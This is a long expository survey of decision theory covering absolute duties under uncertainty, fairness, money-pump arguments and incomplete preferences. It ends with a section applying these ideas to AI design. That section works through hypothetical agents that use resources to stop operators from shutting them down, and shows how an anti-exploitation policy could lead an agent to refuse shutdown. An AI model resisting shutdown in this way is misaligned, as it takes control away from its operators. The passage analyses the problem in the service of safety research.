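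Unlimited redescription can reconcile any behaviour with the theory. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The fair draw passes this test because Bo has almost as strong a claim to the medicine as Ana, and would have a justified complaint if he had no chance of getting it. A doctor who drew lots on Tuesdays and picked a child on Wednesdays could not use the same defence, since the day of the week is no reason to prefer one cure to another.

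We have to decide whether it is rational to care about fairness before we can apply Broome's test. We therefore can't use the sure-thing principle against Diamond, because whether it applies to his example depends on whether he is right about fairness.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with Savage's theorem, which requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. One such assignment gives the outcome "Ana wins a fair draw" whether the coin lands heads or tails. But a draw that Ana wins however the coin lands is not fair, so this assignment is contradictory, not merely absurd like Savage's miserable wet stroll in dry weather.

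The economist Mark Machina (1989) imagined a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The boy loses and asks for another toss, pointing out that she had preferred tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat outright. She replies that he has had his chance. Her answer is sensible, but it relies on a risk that has passed. If she accepted McClennen's principle of separability, she would have to treat her remaining options as if she were facing them for the first time, and so toss again.

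### Extending a duty to uncertain cases

When an agent has a duty not to do something, the value of an act can also depend on what might have happened. For example, if the rule "Never kill an innocent person" is absolute, no amount of good could justify breaking it. Someone who knows all the facts can tell what the rule requires. But an agent may not know whether her act will kill anyone, or whether the man threatening her is an attacker or has made an innocent mistake. Other duties raise similar doubts. For example, she may have forgotten exactly what she promised.

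In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways to extend an absolute duty to cases where the outcome is uncertain. Nora faced the same three choices when she did not know whether her mango was the last.

If the duty forbids any risk of wrongdoing, it forbids far too much. It would rule out driving a friend to the airport, because driving carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. An absolute duty to keep promises would be even more demanding, because almost any action has a tiny chance of breaking a forgotten promise.

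A duty that applies only when the agent is certain of wrongdoing will almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain. So most of the debate is about the alternative, which forbids an act when the probability of wrongdoing is above some threshold.

Under the strictest proposal, each act gets two scores, one for avoiding wrongdoing and one for everything else, and the second scores matter only when the first are equal. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. A driver who followed it would take a detour that reduced the risk of hitting someone from 1 in a million to 0.99 in a million, even if the delay would kill her passenger. She could avoid such results by ignoring very small probabilities, but Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that the verdict then depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose she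 ignores anything less likely than 1 in 1,000. She would count a 1.5 in 1,000 risk of hitting someone on a three-street route, but ignore all of it if she considered the streets separately, with a risk of 0.5 in 1,000 on each.

Another way to make the strictest proposal possible to live by is to forbid only *intentional* harm to the innocent, on the grounds that people know their own intentions. Huemer replies that they may have unconscious ones. He also describes a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot says he did not intend to harm *innocent* people, since the plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. Defenders of the rule would hardly accept this excuse. They would say it is enough that he meant to harm people he had good reason to think innocent, but then they must again explain how likely it has to be that someone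 is innocent before the rule applies.

### Two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) contains the best-known objection to thresholds. In its example, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot them. According to your moral theory, you should kill a murderer to save his victims but must never kill someone who is endangering others by accident. You can't tell whether either skier intends to kill.

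Suppose the threshold for shooting a skier is being 95 per cent sure that he is guilty. You are 96 per cent sure that each of two skiers is guilty, and the two cases are independent. Considered separately, each shooting is therefore permitted. But the probability that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 per cent, so shooting both seems to be forbidden. If each skier has a probability p of being innocent, the probability that at least one of the two is innocent is 2p − p². With 17 skiers, each 96 per cent likely to be guilty, it is slightly more likely than not that at least one is innocent.

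You might answer that you should judge each shot separately. Smith and Jackson then suppose that you can kill both skiers with one bullet. This single act has an 8 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, so the threshold forbids it, but it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

Huemer traces the problem to a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases like that of a bomb-disposal officer who can make a bomb safe by cutting either of two wires but will set it off by cutting both. The skiers' case is different because shooting one has no effect on the other.

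Similar problems affect people who think some goods are worth more than any amount of lesser ones. Suppose a donor thinks a great work of art is worth more than any improvement in lives that are barely worth living, but gives art this priority only when the chance of producing a masterpiece is above some threshold. She has $20,000 and knows two artists who need $10,000 each. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. Considered separately, each gift is a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. But the chance that at least one of the artists produces a masterpiece is above the threshold, so she should make both gifts.

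Huemer objects that adding up the risks, and so refusing the second shot because of the first, would make criminal trials unworkable. A court that convicted 1,000 people, each with 99.9 per cent certainty, would have a 63 per cent chance of having punished at least one innocent person. If each juror had to count only the risks she had helped to create, the standard of proof would depend on her earlier verdicts. A jury that had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need to be 99 per cent sure next time, while another jury needed only 95 per cent.

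### Limits for each person and each choice

David Enoch, Ron Aboodi and Adi Borer replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each person who might be wronged. Each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being an innocent victim, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Their view also permits trials, since a careful court puts no particular innocent person at much risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that the original problem returns when several acts each endanger the same person.

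Huemer's main objection is that the proposal ignores how many people are in danger. He imagines a soldier who can use any of three tactics to end a just war and save many more lives than he takes. In this example, the highest permissible risk to an innocent person is 10 per cent.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any innocent person | Expected number of innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
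| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The proposal forbids the first tactic and permits the other two, although the third is certain to kill a million innocent people. Its defenders could set a limit on expected deaths, but that would mean adding up harms across people, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

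Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* keeps a risk threshold and applies it to each choice. On this view, killing both skiers with one bullet involves two choices, because you could have spared either. Tarsney compares this to a machine on which one button tells a friend a white lie, another steals $1,000 for charity, a third does both and a fourth does neither. Pressing the third button is one movement, but it settles two moral questions. Tarsney admits that the view has a weakness. If you can't shoot the skiers separately, you face a single choice with too high a risk and must let all twenty people die, yet you would be allowed to kill both skiers if you could shoot them one at a time.

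Tarsney also answers the objection that any threshold is arbitrary by deriving one from stochastic dominance, the principle that supported taking the larger box. Suppose he has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise ranks above both of these outcomes, and breaking one ranks below both. If the probability that he promised is 0.5, the two options give him the following chances.

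| Chance of a result at least as good as | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Painting without having promised | 1 | 0.5 |
| Seeing the game without having promised | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a promise | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is at least as good in every row and better in two of them, so he should paint. If the probability of a promise falls to 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of a result in the second row or better, while painting has only a 0.49 chance. Painting no longer dominates, so this argument no longer shows that he should paint.

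The derivation gives a threshold of 0.5, which would let a judge punish someone who was 49 per cent likely to be innocent. Tarsney treats this as a minimum, which leaves room for stricter principles. The derivation also depends on the assumption that keeping a promise is better than any ordinary benefit, not just free of wrongdoing. Without that assumption, painting has no chance of a result as good as seeing the game with a clear conscience, so painting dominates only if he is certain that he promised. This is a serious limitation for duties such as not killing, since people don't earn great moral credit every time they refrain from killing someone. Tarsney notes that the assumption is unnecessary if the agent is uncertain enough about what else is at stake, but then the threshold varies with how uncertain she is and can be close to zero.

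### Multiplying the wrong by its probability

Huemer recommends giving up absolute duties. If killing an innocent person is a wrong of weight W, an act with a probability p of doing so counts as a wrong of weight p × W. Suppose each life you save is worth 1, and killing a guilty skier has a weight of 0. You should shoot one skier if 10 is greater than 0.04W, and both if 20 is greater than 0.08W. Both conditions hold exactly when W is below 250, so the problem of the two skiers disappears, and the number of bullets makes no difference.

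The drawback is that a large enough benefit can justify any wrong. If W is 100, you may knowingly kill an innocent person to save 101 others. Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that if an absolutist maximises expected moral value, and the value of doing good is the same whatever else the act involves, enough good will outweigh the wrong. He also proves that a fixed limit on an act's riskiness must fail. It will give different verdicts on the same acts when we describe them separately and together, and no guidance to someone who has to choose between two forbidden acts, even if one is otherwise just as good and much less likely to be wrong.

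Two kinds of rule pass all of Lee-Stronach's tests. One is the lexicographic rule, which is extremely cautious. The other puts an upper limit on the value of doing good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives is worth at most 100, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Under this rule, a person may not knowingly kill an innocent person to save others, but may take a risk of up to 10 per cent of killing one if it saves enough lives.

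In the skiers case, the limit can require you to let one group die because you have saved the other. Suppose saving n lives is worth 100n/(n + 10), which never reaches 100. Saving ten people is worth 50 and saving twenty is worth about 67. Each shot has a disvalue of 0.04 × 1,000 = 40. Shooting one skier is therefore worth 10, but shooting both is worth about −13, so you may save either group but not both. This is at least consistent, because whether the second shot is right now depends on whether you fired the first. But the second group can fairly ask why their lives count for less because you have already saved someone else.

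Lee-Stronach answers that the moral value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. If someone secures a whole society's happiness by torturing a child, the torture cancels much of the value of his generosity. It is easier to believe that wrongdoing reduces the credit he deserves than that it reduces the value of the lives he saves. The answer also doesn't explain why saving the second group should be worth less than saving the first when both skiers are in fact murderers.

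Seth Lazar accepts an approach based on expected value but thinks it needs substantial changes to fit ordinary morality. One is to allow options, which are permissions to do less than the best, for example when the best would require a great personal sacrifice. Another is to give moral weight to losses people have already incurred. Tarsney seems to go too far in thinking that treating duties as finite values gives up most of what was distinctive about them. Clara can still give her own promises more weight than other people's, though her duties no longer settle a question before she considers how much good is at stake.

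In *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), Sergio Tenenbaum rejects weighting moral verdicts by probability. He argues that someone who can't know whether a certain act is in her power has essentially different acts to choose from, so we cannot treat her situation as a risk-weighted version of a choice under certainty. On this view, someone who knows that the skier is a murderer can stop a murderer, while someone who is 96 per cent sure can only shoot a man who is probably a murderer. We have to ask whether shooting a man who is probably a murderer is permissible, and the answer need not be 96 per cent of one verdict plus 4 per cent of another.

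A driver speeds through a crossing where there is a 1 per cent chance that a child is there, but none is. The standard theory gives this result the same value as speeding through a crossing she knew was empty, yet many people would say that she wronged anyone she might have hit. A defender of the theory can treat "reckless but harmless" as a separate outcome, and Broome's test would allow this, just as it allowed the fair draw. But the value of that outcome then depends on the risk she took, so we can no longer work out how wrong a risk is by first valuing each outcome as if it were certain and then multiplying by its probability.

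Tenenbaum's view therefore keeps duties separate from a quantity to be maximised. So do the thresholds for each person or each choice, which work like Sen's permissibility function. The lexicographic rule keeps them separate only by maximising one quantity before another. Upper limits and Lazar's approach both include duties in a sum. A drawback of separation is that rejecting multiplication does not by itself determine how sure someone needs to be of the skier's guilt.

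### Risks that everyone shares

Governments constantly impose risks on people, and any fixed limit on the chance of harming an innocent person would rule out roads and courts in a large country. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can pass this test because most people both benefit from it and create its risks. A factory that concentrated its pollution on one poor district might fail, even if no resident faced much danger.

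Contractualists, who think moral rules are those that nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about when to assess people's objections to a rule. Suppose driving is worth 100 to each of a million residents but gives each a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and dying counts as a loss of a million. The expected loss is 10, so driving improves each resident's prospects by 90, and everyone has reason to accept it in advance. Afterwards, about ten people have died for the sake of much smaller benefits to others. Ex ante contractualists judge by the prospects and would permit driving, while ex post contractualists judge by the results and find it harder to justify the rule to the ten.

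The same disagreement applies to Bo. If prospects matter, a fair draw gives him something even if he loses, because he had a 50% chance of the medicine. If only results matter, he receives nothing when he loses, and it is harder to justify a draw that lowers the chance of a cure by half a percentage point.

People also have different attitudes to risk. Suppose a government can either reduce air pollution, which would add six months to the average life, or prevent fatal road accidents, which would add three months on average but spare a few people an early death. Lara Buchak argues that officials should evaluate policies using the risk attitudes of the people affected, so they could be obliged to choose road safety if the population is cautious enough. Luc Bovens thinks that someone choosing for another person can reasonably be more cautious than that person would be.

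### Duties in formal logic

Deontic logics, which formalise reasoning about what people ought to do, can combine duties with probabilities. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, build on "stit" logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that". Their models assign a numerical value to each *history*, a complete way that events could unfold. An agent's action rules out some histories but usually leaves several open. The logic distinguishes three kinds of duty.

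- *Objective*: she ought to bring about whatever all her best actions would bring about, given the facts. Here a best action is one that no other action dominates.
- *Subjective*: the same, except that one action has to dominate another in every situation she cannot tell apart from her own.
- *Belief-based*: she ought to bring about whatever is brought about by every action that maximises expected utility according to her beliefs.

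In one example, an anaesthetist is preparing a patient for urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is safe on an empty stomach but deadly otherwise. Because of a mistake in the patient's chart, she does not know that he ate an hour before he arrived. She gives him the anaesthetic and he dies.

Suppose successful surgery is worth 10, death −100, and postponing the operation 0. Objectively, she ought to postpone, since the patient has eaten. Subjectively, if she can't rule out that he has eaten, neither action dominates the other, so she has no duty to choose either. But if she is 99 per cent sure that his stomach is empty, giving the anaesthetic has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and her belief-based duty is to give it. The logic can therefore represent a case in which she causes a death while doing what she ought to do given her beliefs. It can also represent her revising her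 beliefs after learning something she had given a probability of zero, which ordinary conditional probability does not allow.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen hope that proof systems for logics like theirs will help people test the ethical behaviour of AI systems. But the belief-based duty comes entirely from one quantity. With these numbers, the anaesthetist should go ahead whenever she is more than about 91 per cent sure, and that threshold would fall if the surgery were worth more. A modeller could assign killing a patient a value so low that no benefit in the model would justify doing it knowingly, but some risk of killing one would still be acceptable. Each history also has the same value for every agent, which makes it hard to represent duties like Clara's that require each person to give special weight to her own promises.

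## Whether agents who do not maximise can be exploited

Defenders of expected utility theory claim that anyone who violates its axioms is open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her worse off by her own ranking. This argument seems to bypass disagreements that may never be resolved, such as whether a large enough benefit could justify breaking a promise. If Ines's inability to rank law against poetry exposes her to sure losses, she seems to have a reason to rank them, whatever she thinks of the two careers.

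### Paying for what was already free

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because the better title matters more to her than the extra $500. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because $1,000 is too much to give up. The dean charges her $20 each time to swap her contract for the assistant post, then the associate post, then the full professorship. She ends up with her original offer and has lost $60.

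This works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If she knew about all three trades, she would buy the assistant post and stop. Gustafsson thinks a convincing money pump must work on someone who knows the whole sequence, because losing to a person who knows more is no sign of irrationality. In his improved version, the dean announces three offers in advance:

1. She can pay $20 to keep the full professorship and hear no more offers.
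2. If she refuses, she can switch to the associate post for free.
3. If she refuses again, she can switch to the assistant post for free.

If she turns down every offer, she keeps the full professorship and pays nothing. But she can see that she would accept the third offer, since she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with the assistant post, so she would accept the associate post. Refusing the first offer would leave her with the associate post, and she would rather have the full professorship less $20, so she pays the $20.

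Gustafsson constructs a similar pump for people who violate independence. Suppose someone with the common preferences in Allais's problem holds L3, which pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. She would pay $1 to keep it from being replaced by L4, which pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. But if she learned only that her ticket was one of the first 34, she would swap her chance of $2,500 for a certain $2,400. An exploiter says he will offer her that swap if she learns this, unless she pays him $1 now. She foresees that she would accept the swap, which would turn L3 into L4, so she pays. If she had refused both offers, she would have been $1 better off whichever ticket came up. Someone who follows Buchak's theory of risk can have these preferences, so she can be exploited too if she reasons in this way.

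The argument for continuity is weaker. Someone who would not accept any chance of sudden death for a second candy bar will pay a fixed sum to remove even the tiniest risk of death. The seller gives up almost nothing for the money, but the buyer does become safer, so she suffers no sure loss. Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument". The argument applies to people who will pay any sum to reduce a tiny risk of breaking an absolute duty, and they can reply that the reduction is what they wanted.

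### A pump for incomplete preferences

Ines cannot rank a skiing holiday against a beach holiday, and adding or subtracting $20 from either would not change that. Suppose she has a skiing voucher. A dealer offers to swap it for a beach voucher, and then to swap that for a skiing voucher if she pays a $10 fee. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she ends up with the skiing voucher she started with and $10 less.

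Unlike the academic, Ines is free to stop at any point. Gustafsson calls a pump like this non-forcing and admits that it is a poor way to make money, because the dealer may only exchange one voucher for another. Still, making both swaps is clearly a mistake, and Gustafsson argues that if her beliefs and preferences are rational, one of the swaps must be irrational. He blames the first, because by the second she can no longer have the skiing voucher for free. The first swap could not lead to anything she prefers to the skiing voucher and might lead to something worse. He concludes that a rational person avoids such steps, a principle we can call precaution.

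Precaution protects Ines from this dealer but exposes her to another, who announces four offers.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skiing, less $10 | She hears offer 2 |
| 2 | Skiing, less $20 | She hears offer 3 |
| 3 | Beach, free | She hears offer 4 |
| 4 | Beach, less $10 | Skiing, free |

She reasons backwards.

1. At offer 4, she cannot rank the two results, so she might choose either.
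2. Refusing offer 3 might therefore leave her with the beach less $10, and could not get her anything she prefers to the free beach holiday. By precaution, she would accept offer 3.
3. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between skiing less $20 and a free beach holiday. She cannot rank these, so she might choose either.
4. Refusing offer 1 might therefore leave her with skiing less $20, and could not get her anything she prefers to skiing less $10. By precaution, she accepts offer 1.

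So she pays $10 for a voucher she could have kept. This pump is forcing, because the principles require her to pay at the only offer she actually faces. The dealer could take a large sum by adding more rounds before these four, with higher fees in the earlier rounds, provided that small differences in money never decide her comparison.

An obvious answer is that Ines should refuse all four offers. Gustafsson's reply depends on *decision-tree separability*, the principle that only what can still happen matters. This is his version of the principle McClennen rejects. At offer 4, nothing that can still happen makes it irrational for Ines to take the beach holiday less $10, so she can't rely on her rationality to make her refuse.

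But Ines might be able to rely on something else, such as Bewley's assumption of inertia, under which people keep what they have unless they clearly prefer a change. If she knows that she always does this, she can refuse every offer without risk. Gustafsson answers that his argument for precaution makes no assumptions about how confident she is. This is hard to accept, because the point of precaution is to avoid a bad result that might happen, and Ines is certain that this one won't.

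### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is trying to exploit the agent. He starts from an example of Leonard Savage's, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small compared with the price of the car. But the man would not spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car, so he can see in advance that buying it would be a mistake.

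In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) proves that someone can avoid all predictable mistakes in every finite sequence of choices and chance events only if their preferences are complete and transitive, satisfy independence, and obey a form of the sure-thing principle. If the preferences also meet continuity and some conditions on how they relate across states of the world, they can be represented by expected utility.

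Hammond gets completeness partly from a definition. He counts two options as indifferent whenever neither would be regrettable in a choice between them, so he has no separate category for options a person cannot rank. Changing the definition would not be enough to allow Ines's preferences, because his other assumptions also exclude them. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) states one of these assumptions formally. Roughly, if two decision trees offer the same gambles, the same gambles must be acceptable in both. Suppose Ines is choosing between law, better-paid law and poetry, in one of three orders.

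| Tree | First choice | If she continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take better-paid law or continue | Law or poetry |
| 2 | Take poetry or continue | Law or better-paid law |
| 3 | Take law or continue | Better-paid law or poetry |

In tree 2 she would never take lower-paid law, so it must be unacceptable in all three trees. In tree 1, if she may continue in order to become a poet, she may then take lower-paid law instead, because she cannot rank the two. So she may not continue, and poetry is unacceptable. In tree 3, if she may continue in order to take better-paid law, she may then choose poetry instead. So better-paid law is also unacceptable, which leaves her with no acceptable option.

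The argument assumes that once Ines has turned down better-paid law in tree 1, she forgets about it and treats law and poetry as equally open. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) reports that Mark Machina described this assumption as "snipping" the tree at the current choice and throwing the rest away. Hammond and Gustafsson both need some version of this assumption.

### Remembering what one has turned down

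The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that money pumps for completeness depend on an assumption that is probably false, namely that the agent will not follow a policy of refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. If Ines follows this policy, she won't pay $10 to buy back the skiing voucher she gave up. In the sequence of four offers, she would refuse the fourth because she had just turned down the chance to have the beach holiday for free. In tree 1, she would not take lower-paid law after turning down better-paid law. To follow the policy, she has to remember which options she has turned down, but she doesn't need to foresee later offers.

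Taken literally, the policy is too strict. Suppose Ines swaps skiing for the beach, and then the beach resort closes. She can now pay $10 to go skiing or stay at home. Under the policy, she must stay at home, although she would much rather ski. She should therefore use the policy only to choose between options she cannot rank.

Even in this form, it makes her choice depend on the past. Suppose her sister has the same preferences and received a beach voucher as a present. If a dealer offers each of them skiing in exchange for her beach voucher and $10, the sister may accept but Ines must refuse, although they have the same options and would enjoy them equally. Gustafsson regards the lost chance of free skiing as a sunk cost, which should not affect what Ines does now.

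This is a good reason to deny that rationality *requires* her to follow the policy, but it gives us little reason to think she would be wrong to follow it. She uses the policy only when either option is acceptable, so it never makes her take an option she likes less. She could toss a coin in these cases, and the policy is surely no worse than that, since it also prevents sure losses. The more serious drawback is that the policy gradually narrows her choices. Each time she turns something down, she rules out everything worse than it in later choices between options she cannot rank, so she behaves a little more like someone with a complete ranking.

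### Keeping to a plan

Ines could instead decide at the start to refuse all four offers and carry out that plan. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* recommends looking at the whole decision tree, choosing an end point at which one has not lost money for nothing, and sticking to the route that leads there. Its example is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He refuses trades when he knows that somebody is trying to money-pump him.

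Following a plan requires more foresight than remembering what one has turned down, since nobody can plan for offers she doesn't expect. It can also require acting against a present preference. The academic could keep her full professorship only by turning down an assistant post she prefers to it. Gustafsson distinguishes six ways a plan might make someone stick to it, and rejects them all.

| How the plan works | Gustafsson's objection |
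|---|---|
| She follows it against her present preference | If her preferences cover everything she cares about, this is irrational |
| She changes her preferences to fit it | If she has to change them to avoid a loss, the original ones still seem irrational |
| She becomes unable to depart from it | People can depart from their plans, and a way of binding herself would be an extra option, which might be costly |
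| She has a higher-order preference for being steadfast | Her overall preferences should already include this |
| She counts having kept to it as part of the outcome | A past decision is no reason to do anything now |
| She follows it unless she prefers not to | If she prefers neither option, departing from the plan is not irrational |

Not everyone who violates the axioms needs the same kind of plan. The academic and the person with Allais's preferences must at some point turn down an option they prefer, so they face the objections to acting against one's preferences or changing them. Ines never has to do this, so she can use the mildest kind of plan, in the last row, where the only objection is that nothing obliges her to follow it.

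The objection in the fifth row depends on a judgement about what is worth caring about. To stop people from escaping every money pump by redescribing the outcomes, Gustafsson applies a test like Broome's and argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having kept to a plan or avoided a pump. He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal theory of rationality. Proofs about decision trees cannot settle whether he is right, and someone who values constancy for its own sake could reasonably disagree.

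### Accepting the loss

Others accept that an agent might lose money but deny that this makes her preferences irrational. Exploiters are rare, and odd preferences might do more good than harm. Suppose Ines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting someone who could take $1,000 from her. Having no ranking between law and poetry then costs her $1 on average, and forcing herself to rank them might easily be worse for her than losing $1.

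Gustafsson replies that the loss is only a sign that her preferences are irrational. In his view, preferences that would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, including those with no exploiters. We can reject that principle, but Ines would then have to say that her preferences are rational even though, if the dealer did turn up, they might lead her to knowingly pay for something she could have had for free. The dealer is unlikely to turn up, which is a good reason not to worry about the gap, but it doesn't justify what she would do if he did.

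Another objection is that money-pump arguments prove too much. Suppose someone offers you a little more money at each step of an infinite series, but you must return it all and pay a fee if you never stop. It seems you should always take one more step, and so you lose money. Gustafsson answers that if you looked ahead, you would not accept every offer. You would miss a larger sum wherever you stopped, so he concludes that missing a sure gain is not by itself a sign of irrationality, though paying for something you could have kept is.

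Accepting separability can cost money too, as when Hana had to pay for a deposit to win Tom's trust. So a consistent maximiser can also pay to guard against her own later choices. Hana's case is not a money pump, though, because Tom's response depended on how he expected her to reason.

### Which procedures are exposed

Many of the people who seemed to depart from maximisation are safe from exploitation, because their choices fit a single ranking once the outcomes are described more fully. Marta, who wants the crew to live, has an ordinary ranking with broader goals. Nora treats the last mango as a different outcome from any other mango, so her ranking contains no cycle for anyone to exploit. Leila distinguishes saving a taxi fare from selling a visit to a friend. A team reasoner in Bacharach's theory ranks plans by the group's objective. She may lose her own money to someone who defects,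 which is a different danger from a money pump.

The fuller descriptions have to mention something it makes sense to care about. Gustafsson discusses someone who ranks an option lower when choosing it would make her a coward. He argues that the outcome should include the cowardice but not the menu of options, which only explains why the choice was cowardly. Similarly, Nora should care about depriving other guests, not the number of mangoes as such.

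Menu dependence makes an agent easier to exploit if she has only a rule about menus and forgets the options she has passed up. Xu's modest guest, for example, takes the second-largest slice of cake on offer. Suppose the host offers her a large slice first, and then a small and a medium one together. She declines the large slice, forgets it, and takes the small one, although she would have taken the medium one if all three had been offered together. If she foresaw this, she might pay a little to have the medium slice set aside for her, even though she could get it for free by remembering that the large slice had been offered.

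The past matters for Dr. Chang too. Like Machina's mother, Dr. Chang would have reason to toss the coin again after each result if the last toss didn't count, and a dealer could charge for every toss. Treating a win in a fair draw as a separate outcome prevents this, and Gustafsson's test allows that treatment if it is rational to care about fairness. So even on his view, the past can affect what is rational now when it bears on something a person may rationally value. He denies only that a person may rationally care about having once turned down a free skiing voucher.

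Ines, people with Allais's preferences and people with genuine preference cycles remain exposed if they accept separability.

### The dispute about AI

Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, used results like these to argue that capable artificial agents will tend to maximise expected utility. *On The Independence Axiom* summarises the usual argument: anyone who violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is exploitable, and nobody wants to be exploitable, so everyone should maximise expected utility. It treats independence as the controversial axiom and the other three as relatively uncontroversial.

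*There are no coherence theorems* rejects an earlier step of the argument. The representation theorems apply only to agents who satisfy the axioms, and do not prove that any agent will satisfy them. Money-pump arguments are supposed to show this, but they are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. Thornley also distinguishes the philosophers' claim that rational agents *must* satisfy an axiom from the prediction that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will*.

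The distinction weakens Gustafsson's argument as a guide to AI. Even if he is right that rationality does not require Ines to remember what she has turned down, a designer could build a system that does remember, and it would keep its incomplete preferences without losing money. A more modest version of the older argument still holds. A system that repeatedly paid for things it could have for free would waste resources, so its designers or its training would tend to remove the fault, though they could do so without giving it complete preferences.

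Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent running a factory will make 10 units if its operators shut it down after one day and 30 if it runs for two. The operators will shut it down early with probability 0.5, and it can prevent this by using resources worth 1 unit. An agent that maximises expected output expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 units if it leaves the operators alone and 29 if it stops them, so it stops them. Thornley proposes giving the agent no preference between running for one day and running for two, while it still prefers more output to less over any given period. It would then not value the extra day enough to use resources to secure it.

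The gap by itself does not ensure that the agent leaves the operators alone. If we represent the gap by a set of utility functions, some give the second day a high value and rank stopping the operators higher, while others rank leaving them alone higher, so the agent could choose either. It needs a further rule, such as comparing output separately for each length of time it might run. If it runs for two days, it makes 30 units by leaving the operators alone and 29 by stopping them, so leaving them alone is better under this rule.

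The policy that protects Ines from sure losses could also give this agent a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose the agent once turned down a shutdown after making 10 units, and must now choose between continuing and a shutdown after making 9. It cannot rank these two options, so under the policy it must refuse the shutdown, which is worse than the one it turned down before. Anyone who combines the two ideas has to check that protecting the agent from exploitation does not bring back the preference they wanted to leave out.

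Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. It is not sufficient because expected utility theory places no limits on which preferences are acceptable. They cite Thornley, Adam Bales and Sami Petersen among recent critics of the view that advanced AI must conform to the theory. They suggest designing tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a particular task but do not form a single utility function.

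Aligning an assistant with its user's preferences is difficult because these change over time, conflict across contexts and may be antisocial. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose that developers instead align each system with norms for its social role, negotiated by the people affected. For example, an accounting assistant might refuse to help a client hide income because a good accountant would refuse. The norms would work somewhat like Sen's permissibility function, by ruling out some ways of serving the client. But when several acceptable options remain, or two norms conflict, the assistant still needs a way to choose, and exploiters could target whatever method it uses.

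### Measuring how far AI systems maximise

Any behaviour fits some objective, so a test of whether an AI system maximises has to measure how well a limited kind of objective fits. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks an objective at random and then finds a policy that nearly maximises it. They count a policy as goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it. In simulated environments with ten states and four actions, the policies that scored highest tended to reach more states and to get stuck in the same state less often.

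In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) measures how closely language models' choices follow expected utility. Helzner fits the Boltzmann formula to the choices, with α measuring how reliably a model picks the better option. A model with an α of 0 chooses at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always choosing the best option. If one of two gambles has an expected utility 0.02 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, a model with an α of 110 picks it about nine times as often as the other, while a model with an α of 52 picks it less than three times as often.

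Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, on two tasks. In one, the models chose which insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, they chose between gambles on urns, some with unclear odds. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls how random its output is. The table gives the estimated change in α per unit of temperature, with 90 per cent intervals.

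| | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

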